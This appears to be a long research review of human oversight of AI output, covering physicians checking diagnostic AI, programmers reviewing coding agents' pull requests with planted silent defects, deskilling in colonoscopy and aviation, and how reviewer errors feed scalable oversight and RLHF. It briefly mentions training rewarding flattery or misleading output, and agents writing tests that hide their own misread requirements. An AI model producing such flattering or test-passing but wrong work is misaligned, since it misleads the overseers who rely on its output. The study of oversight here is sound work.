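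The sources that CORA cited gave physicians a useful clue. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority of the physicians who rated the question judged that at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when a majority judged that none did. But apparent support could also mislead them. Among physicians who were right at first when CORA was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their answer if they saw no support in the sources, and only 8 of 23 did if they saw some. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Still, training in how to judge whether a source supports an answer seems more promising than another general warning. These physicians had written down their own answers before seeing CORA's, so an independent first assessment didn't solve the problem.

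AI advice doesn't always do more good than harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting 29 errors and overturning 38 right judgments. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large benefit seen in the dermatology study. Time pressure didn't make experts overturn right judgments more often, though it did seem to make the resulting errors larger.

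A very accurate AI does not guarantee that physicians using it will be as accurate. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians who had access to it scored 76%. Sánchez suggests that a mark on a mammogram is easy to check by looking at the marked area, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This could plausibly explain why AI has helped more with screening than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested it directly. The explanation also covers only mistaken marks, because when the software misses a cancer, the radiologist has no marked area to check.

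A better average can also hide worse results for some patients. In the imagined example, patients whose cancers the software misses would have been better off if the radiologist had worked without it. If those cancers are mostly of one kind or in one group of women, the harm to that group could be serious even while the hospital's overall figures improve. Trainers could use a list of these missed cancers to choose practice examples, but individual radiologists would have trouble compiling such a list from their own work.

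Clinicians may not notice when software performs poorly overall. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they have little chance to judge how a system performs across a hospital.

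## Programmers reviewing AI-written code

Programmers can run AI-written code to test it before anyone reads it, but clinicians mostly can't test an AI's work this way. To find an error that the tests miss, someone has to understand the code.

### What the tests leave to the reviewer

A programmer usually proposes a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before someone *merges* it (adds it to the main program). The reviewer sees a description of the change, the lines it adds and removes, and the results of automated tests. An AI *coding agent* can plan a change, edit the files, run the tests and open the pull request with little human help.

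Each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. Tests are very good at catching code that crashes or breaks a feature they already cover, but they can't catch a mistake on an input that nobody thought to try. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have misread the requirement both times, and then the wrong code will match the wrong expected answer.

Code that passes its tests may still be unacceptable. A post by mustaphah titled *Study Finds Half of AI-Generated SWE-bench Pull Requests Would Not Be Merged* summarises research on AI agents' solutions from 2024 and 2025 to a benchmark of real software problems. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Maintainers can reject code for its style as well as its errors, so this doesn't mean that half were faulty.

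*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) points out that people who change unfamiliar code without AI will probably fail if they don't understand it first. But someone reviewing an AI's change can approve it after it passes the tests, and nothing will correct them if they wrongly believe they understand it. According to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents do tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

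*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers about which bugs in AI-written code are hardest to diagnose. Syntax errors, which programming tools detect automatically, were among the easiest. The hard ones included misunderstood instructions, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted *edge cases*, inputs at the limits of what the code has to handle.

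### A fault that passes its tests

Suppose a gym wants a list of the times when a room is in use. The list should combine classes that overlap but keep back-to-back classes separate. An agent writes this function in Python:

```python
def busy_times(classes):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(classes):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
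        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function goes through the classes in order of starting time. If a class overlaps the previous entry, the function extends that entry; otherwise, it adds a new one. The first two rows below are the agent's tests.

| Classes | Correct answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9–11 and 10–12 | 9–12 | 9–12 |
| 9–10 and 13–14 | 9–10 and 13–14 | 9–10 and 13–14 |
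| 9–10 and 10–11 | 9–10 and 10–11 | 9–11 |

The third row shows the error. The sign `<=` means "less than or equal to", so the function treats a class that starts at 10 as overlapping one that ends at 10. The sign should be `<`. Many textbook versions of this function combine intervals that touch, so the line could look reassuringly familiar to an experienced programmer.

The third test takes one line to write, but it is hard to notice that the gym's rule covers back-to-back classes and that neither existing test does.

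### The coding-agent experiment

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted almost exactly this fault in an experiment, and only 1 of the 12 people who encountered it fixed it.

The experiment had 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, its code passed the required tests but had a *silent defect*. For the third, its code failed the tests, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

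Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. After each task, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5 that the final code met all the requirements.

| What the silent defect did | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Combined back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Dropped members from the register if they attended a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first listed status instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
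| Kept a member's first listed request for a place instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Treated the labels "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Ignored refunds when adding up a bill | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants were about as confident when 8% of them had fixed the defect as when 75% had. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

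Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but they give no detection rate or average confidence for those tasks. They also don't report confidence for the tasks with correct code, or how often participants wrongly objected to it. Readers therefore can't calculate discrimination (d′) from the results.

Misplaced confidence appeared in early research on AI coding assistants too. In 2022, Perry and colleagues at Stanford University reported that people who used an assistant on security-related tasks wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Gao and colleagues cite an early study by Pearce and colleagues that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code from the assistant GitHub Copilot. Neither result is a good guide to the security of code from current models. The overconfidence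 seems to have persisted, since Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaufman and colleagues that found programmers to be poor and overconfident judges of AI-generated assertions (statements that code checks while it runs).

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more useful, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But participants who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than the others. A manager might learn something by asking a reviewer, "Did you check this one more carefully than usual?", though people may answer less honestly when their job depends on it.

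Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. These rates are imprecise because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success. Subject expertise seems to have mattered more than familiarity with the tool, as it did for the radiology residents.

### Where the checking went wrong

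In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did some checking of the agent's code beyond the required tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far that checking got.

| Stage reached | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
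| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. In about two thirds of the failures, they either relied only on the required tests or made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

Even a sensible test could miss the fault in the billing code. The code ignored refunds, so a test with a cancelled charge would have passed. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should then be zero.

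In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant. This resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" in the Berlin simulator.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewers find more defects. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed a defect, compared with 43% when they missed one. A company that judged reviewers by keyboard activity could easily reward the wrong ones. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish successful checks from unsuccessful ones.

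### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people more careful with the next task. Overall, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects they met before the round's visible failure and 40% of those they met after it, though the timing seemed to matter.

| When the silent defect came | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Before the visible failure | 14 of 36 (39%) |
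| Immediately after it | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After it, with a correct task in between | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The difference between the last two rows is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). It could mean that a failure makes programmers alert and a single success relaxes them again. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, because only six people contributed to the bottom row and the defects varied in difficulty.

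There are further reasons for doubt. If the failure's effect had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The counts in the table also add up to 27, not the reported 28. If the missing success belongs in the bottom row, the difference from the row above could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14 on an exact test).

In the Berlin simulator, students were still checking nearly every reading two hours after a single early failure. Programmers may find it harder to keep checking this thoroughly, because they have to work out what to check each time, while the students knew exactly which readings to open.

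### Why merge and revert figures don't measure detection

Public records cover far more code than any experiment, but they don't include a list of the errors that reviewers missed.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 567 pull requests that developers made with the agent Claude Code in early 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of comparable pull requests made without an agent. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of those made with the agent needed no revision, compared with 58.5% of those made without one. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) covers a larger set of 6,819 agent-written pull requests, of which developers modified only about 24% before accepting them.

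A pull request can go through unrevised because it was correct or because nobody noticed its errors, so the remaining 76% is not a measure of quality. The figure would be 100% if reviewers approved everything without reading it.

The share of changes that programmers later *revert* (undo) has a similar weakness. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. Merged pull requests per developer roughly doubled within ten months, and the share that were reverts fell slightly.

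For an error to show up as a revert, the reviewer has to miss it, someone has to notice it later, and that person has to undo the change instead of patching it. These invented teams have the same number of reverts:

| Per thousand pull requests | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Missed errors | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Share of missed errors later reverted | 50% | 50% | 20% |
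| Reverts | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Team B's reviewers catch a much smaller share of errors than Team A's, but the difference doesn't show because Team B has a better AI. Team C lets through more than twice as many errors as either of the others, but looks no worse because it later reverts a smaller share of them. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss many defects and conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

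*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) used later fixes of any kind as a better measure of missed errors. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for merged agent pull requests as for human ones in the same projects. This suggests that more errors got past review in the agents' code, but it doesn't show whether reviewers caught a smaller share of them, because the agents may have made more errors to begin with.

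### How much review AI-written code gets

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, and the average pull request received less human review.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

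Reviewers with twice the load probably examined each change less closely than before, although an approval without comments can also follow a careful review. Workload seems a better explanation than special trust in AI, because pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month, and they received slightly more comments.

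In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers on projects that had adopted agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened on projects without agent activity, so working with agents probably didn't cause the change.

Other open-source studies do find that agents' code gets less human attention, though how much less depends heavily on the data. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 79% of agent pull requests in one dataset and 49% in another went through with no outside comment or review. After adjusting for change size and project popularity, it found that an agent's pull request had 64% lower odds of human review than a person's. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers projects by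 AI developers, the gap was typically about 8 percentage points and disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor.

Human review of AI-written code may even be increasing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human code. The paper warns that a reasonable change of method can reverse such results. One difficulty is deciding whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

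*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI agents were the only reviewers on 58% of the agent-written pull requests that had any recorded review. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, of whom only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in showing that human reviewers are struggling.

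### Training code reviewers

The two rounds of the coding-agent experiment are the closest thing to a training result for AI-written code. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the second round.

| Silent-defect tasks | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 33 | 32 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
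| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 (28%) | 18 (51%) |

People checked about as often as before, but they were better at understanding what they found. In the first round they recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 tasks where they had evidence of it, and in the second round in 19 of 20. The improvements in recognising and fixing defects remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty.

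This improvement is encouraging given how little feedback participants received. But they all received it, so practice with the tasks could have produced the same improvement. One participant also reported checking more thoroughly because there might be "a trap in the questions". That caution makes sense when four of every six tasks involve faulty code, but it might not last at work. Without a false alarm rate, it's also unclear how much of the gain came from general suspicion. Average confidence in the silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so the feedback didn't teach people to recognise when they had missed something.

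None of the studies of AI-written code described here compared trained reviewers with untrained ones. Older experiments on human-written software offer some guidance. In 2022, Braz and colleagues had 150 people, most of them with several years of professional experience, review code that contained a security vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve their chances further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code.

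Most of those reviewers evidently had the skill to find the vulnerability but weren't looking for it. Telling reviewers to focus on security takes little effort and is probably worth doing for AI-written code too. It wouldn't help with the gym timetable, where the fault has nothing to do with security.

In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili published an experiment in which graduate students inspected not code but requirements documents, which set out what a program should do. Some students followed step-by-step procedures for finding particular kinds of fault. They found more faults overall than students with a general checklist, who did no better than those with no set method. The procedures also didn't make students worse at finding other kinds of fault, a common worry about targeted training. Some later replications failed to find the advantage.

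These trials support giving reviewers a specific task, such as testing every boundary in the requirements, rather than telling them to be careful. The coding-agent experiment also supports this, because general checks rarely exposed the defect. How well the older results apply to AI-written code depends on whether AI and human errors are alike. Gao and colleagues report that the bugs practitioners find hardest to diagnose in AI-written code resemble those human developers make. Spinellis argues that AI errors are harder to see because a model's code looks plausible even when it's wrong. Both could be true if AI makes familiar kinds of errors but leaves fewer outward signs of carelessness.

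Programming is an unusually easy field for running a proper trial. A trainer could seed an error by changing `<` to `<=` and use a single test to prove that the code was wrong. Half of the exercises could use correct code, to measure false alarms. Agents' own mistakes would make better exercises than seeded errors. Barnett's method of linking merged pull requests to later fixes could supply thousands of changes that had already passed a project's checks.

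## Whether using the assistant weakens the skill needed to check it

Exercises built from an agent's past mistakes help only reviewers who understand the code well enough to learn from them. Regular use of an assistant might weaken that understanding, or keep a beginner from developing it.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, and not using it

Suppose a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software didn't mark. This mistake has at least three possible explanations, and it isn't enough on its own to tell them apart.

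| Explanation | Performance without the software | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist has lost the skill | Used to be good, now worse | Practice without the software |
| The radiologist never acquired it | Was never good | Teaching |
| The radiologist has the skill but pays less attention when the software is on | Still good | Lighter workload, better incentives, seeded errors |

Only the top row is deskilling in the strict sense, though people often use the word for all three.

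Testing people without the assistant helps separate these explanations, but it measures only indirectly how well they catch an AI's errors. In the eye-tracking study of mammograms, readers working alone could find most of the cancers that the AI missed, so an unaided test would not have shown how many of those cancers they overlooked when using the AI.

An unaided test also gives too little weight to the cases the assistant misses. If software marks 90% of tumours, the radiologist's skill matters most for the other 10%. A drop in unaided performance would do little harm while the software was running if it came entirely from tumours the software always marks, but it would be much more serious if it came entirely from those the software misses.

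### Two colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the large bowel. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around a suspected polyp on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. The number of missed adenomas is unknown, so this rate depends on the patients as well as the endoscopist.

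*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

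Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They found no significant change between the phases before and after AI.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
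| Later unaided work | On AI-free days, between days with AI | After the AI had gone |
| AI-assisted colonoscopies per endoscopist | About 40 | About 130 |
| What counted as a find | Adenoma of any size | Polyp of at least 5 mm, by the endoscopist's estimate |
| Unaided rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% experienced, 31.9% inexperienced |
| Unaided rate afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% experienced, 36.3% inexperienced |

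The fall in the Polish study is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But something other than the AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the data nearly doubled, and busier endoscopists may have spent less time on each. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the examinations took.

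The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. If 40% of the earlier patients had one, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 71% of those patients. The same performance would produce a rate of 22.4% if about 32% of the later patients had one. That would be a large drop, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. However, the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

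Even with the AI on, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, lower than the earlier unaided rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have become less careful whether or not they were using the AI.

The decline was much larger among the five female endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's decline could easily be chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, and unusually high results tend to fall even when nothing has changed. Each centre contributed between 197 and 201 colonoscopies to the earlier period, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the study included every eligible procedure.

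The Norwegian study is larger, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless. For the experienced endoscopists, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in the raw rates runs from a fall of 4.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.7, which excludes a lasting fall of 6 points in this measure but not one of 3. For the inexperienced group, the adjusted result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 7. Three of the seven endoscopists in this group did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That phase came about 17 months after the first on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

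Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish decline may have been mostly in small adenomas, since the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little chance to become dependent on it.

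If AI did cause the Polish decline, forgetting seems an unlikely explanation. These endoscopists had nearly 28 years of experience on average and had each done only about 40 AI-assisted colonoscopies, plus perhaps 20 more in a familiarisation period that the study excluded. They may have got used to the box appearing and searched less actively when the AI was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people become less motivated and focused. That is closer to a loss of effort than a loss of skill, even though the decline appeared in unaided work.

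A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning could also affect the results of a study that long. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured how often endoscopists using the AI found polyps that it had missed.

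### Learning a programming library with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people acquiring a skill is stronger, because it includes a randomised trial. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write a full, correct solution to both tasks. All 52 then took a quiz on the library without AI.

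According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial, programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The paper's figure of 4.15 points out of 27 implies a slightly smaller gap, about 15 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01). The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster, but all of them finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 without AI did not.

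The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code and were the part of the quiz most like reviewing an AI's work. This result is tentative because Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to analyse the question types separately. A plausible reason for it is that programmers without AI got more practice at debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

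Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
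| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 in the top three averaged about 33%. So some people still learned while using the assistant. But people chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in the library or quicker to understand it. The trial doesn't show that telling the others to ask such questions would have doubled their scores.

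The people who repeatedly had the AI fix their code did worst and took the longest, averaging 31 minutes. They presumably ran into many problems but solved few themselves. A manager judging by time spent might have assumed they were learning a lot.

The trial measured learning over about an hour, among people who received a flat fee and had no need to use Trio again. Someone who has to maintain the code for a year might well catch up. The quiz showed a gap in knowledge that reviewers need, but it didn't ask anyone to review an AI's output, so it didn't measure the share of AI errors they catch.

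### What airline pilots retain

Pilots have had much longer to lose skills to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots who had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours. The pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation, and the researchers recorded significant errors.

The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, although only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells pilots how to steer. When they flew an arrival without either, they went off course on only 1 of 48 occasions. They strayed from the assigned speed or altitude somewhat more often than with the autopilot, but the difference was not significant.

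The 16 pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Nearly all could still operate the older radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

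The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments fail. This resembles a test for omission errors.

| Pilots, of 16 | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or nearly stalled | 12 | 6 | 15 |

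The pilots noticed almost every failure, but often didn't check other instruments or prevent the consequences. All five who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. The airspeed failure was especially hard because every airspeed display was wrong. The pilots may have been more alert than usual, since people in a simulator study expect something to go wrong.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the decline in skill from the pilots' reports that their early training had been thorough. Some of the navigation errors may reflect poor attention rather than lost skill. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more of these errors (a correlation of 0.56). They may have stopped following the computer's work years ago, or their minds may just have wandered that day.

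A 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues provides better evidence of forgetting. They trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots retained most of their skill at handling the controls, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. The study involved no automation, so it shows which skills fade without practice but doesn't measure how much practice pilots lose by using an autopilot.

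Manual control may be less durable than these results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand and concluded that automation erodes fine control of the aircraft. But mental skills matter more for people who review an AI's diagnoses or code, because their job is largely to keep track of a problem and recognise when something doesn't fit.

### Practice without the assistant

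A popular remedy is to have professionals work periodically without the assistant. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) proposes investigating regular sessions with the AI off, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that employers should require structured practice without AI. Neither reports testing whether this helps people catch an AI's errors, and no published experiment appears to have measured this with a modern AI assistant.

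The closest evidence comes from older automation. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave people much the same simulated-flight tasks as in the 1993 experiment on complacency, with the engine task automated. Participants detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task themselves for 10 minutes before it was automated again, and they detected significantly more failures over the remaining 40 minutes or so.

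Everyone in one group took over the task, while in another only people who had been monitoring poorly did. Those people might have improved anyway, so the first group is better evidence. Ten minutes is probably too short to rebuild a lost skill. The break may instead have drawn people's attention back to the engine gauges, which would make it a remedy for complacency rather than for lost skill. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last until the next day.

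*The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) provides better evidence that doing a task builds skill at supervising it. Eighteen people either controlled a moving display by hand or watched it move automatically, and had to detect changes in how it behaved. Those who controlled it were faster and more accurate, and kept an advantage when they later switched to watching. Practice at watching didn't help people who later took control. If the same holds for AI, years of approving an assistant's drafts may not teach a junior lawyer to write one. But people controlling a system by hand can sometimes feel a fault, and a lawyer drafting a contract gets no such physical cue. MITRE, a US research organisation, also describes an experiment in its review of older research in which people detected failures better under automatic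 control.

The Polish colonoscopy study gives reason to doubt that scheduling unaided work preserves skill. After the AI was introduced, 47% of the colonoscopies in the data were still done without it, so if the AI caused the decline, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. But endoscopists usually get no feedback when they miss a polyp, so AI-free days might do more if they used cases with known answers and included a review of the misses.

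Practice also has to cover the right problems. In the pilot study by Casner and colleagues, seven of the 16 pilots said their regular training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings. Those seven did no better than the others on any of the three failures. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but the researchers suggest the training may cover only a few familiar failures. That would fit the simulator experiment in which varied surprises prepared pilots better than predictable ones.

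### Judging first

A less disruptive way to keep practising is to form a judgment before seeing the AI's. Sánchez describes this as part of healthy reliance on AI, an idea presented as not yet tested as a whole. Cognitive forcing functions, some of which require users to answer before they see the AI's advice, reduced acceptance of wrong advice within a single session. There seems to be no trial of whether months of answering first would preserve a clinician's skill.

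Writing an answer before seeing the assistant's has limits even in the short term, as the dermatologists who used CORA found. When a full answer would take too long, a reviewer could write one for a random tenth of cases, or only a short prediction, such as which functions a code change should affect.

A hospital that stored clinicians' first answers, given before they see the AI's, could also track each clinician's unaided accuracy over the years without a separate exam. However, clinicians who know the AI's answer is coming may put less effort into their own.

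### Testing people regularly

Ordinary work records are a poor substitute for testing people without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data now collected on AI use are much better at showing how people apply existing skills than how they develop new ones. Two programmers can produce equally good code with AI even if only one of them could have written it alone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site and linked them to entrants in major contests that ban AI. The patterns are consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI to supplement their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice. The evidence is observational, and winning a programming contest is different from reviewing code.

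Routine results are also too noisy to reveal a decline in one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by the same endoscopist before the fall and 820 after it. A test using recorded cases with known answers would need far fewer. If each recording contained a polyp and the endoscopist's success rate fell from 80% to 60%, about 80 recordings before the fall and 80 after it would be enough. The test would also need some recordings without polyps to measure false alarms.

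Aviation rules already limit how long pilots can go without practice. As Casner and colleagues explain, US pilots inactive for more than six months can't fly under the more demanding rules for instrument flight. The right interval for radiologists or programmers is unknown, because nobody has measured how quickly their ability to catch an AI's errors declines.

An employer also needs to test professionals with the assistant on, using planted errors in its output and cases as difficult as those in the unaided test. If a radiologist does well alone but poorly on cancers the software fails to mark, more practice without the software would probably help less than a rule to search the whole image before turning on the marks.

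## What the evidence implies for scalable oversight

A hospital can run that test because specialists can establish which scans show cancer. Scalable oversight has to work even when nobody can establish the right answer, because the AI is better at answering the question than anyone who could check its work. Researchers hope that people can still judge such systems, usually with help from other AI.

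Hopes for scalable oversight depend on at least three assumptions. People must still be able to find errors as models improve. Help from AI must make people better judges even when the AI is wrong. And results with today's models must still hold when the gap in ability between models and people is much larger.

### How a judgment becomes a training signal

When a reviewer at work misses an error, it usually harms only the people who rely on that output. The effects can spread further if a developer uses the reviewer's judgment to train a model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training then rewards the model for wrong answers the reviewer approved and penalises it for correct answers the reviewer rejected. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, such as flattery or misleading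 information.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged as wrong | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Correct outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 55 | 945 | 1,000 |

Of the 55 flags, 49 (89%) penalise correct work. If the same reviewers judged a model that was wrong 20% of the time, only 40% of their flags would penalise correct work. People tend to become more reluctant to object when errors are rare, but that wouldn't help much. With the same ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones (a d′ of about 1.1), reviewers who rejected only 1% of correct outputs would flag about 10 correct outputs and 2 wrong ones.

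This sounds worse for training than it is. If an approval earns the model 1 point and a flag earns it nothing, then on average

reward for a correct output − reward for a wrong one = detection rate − false alarm rate

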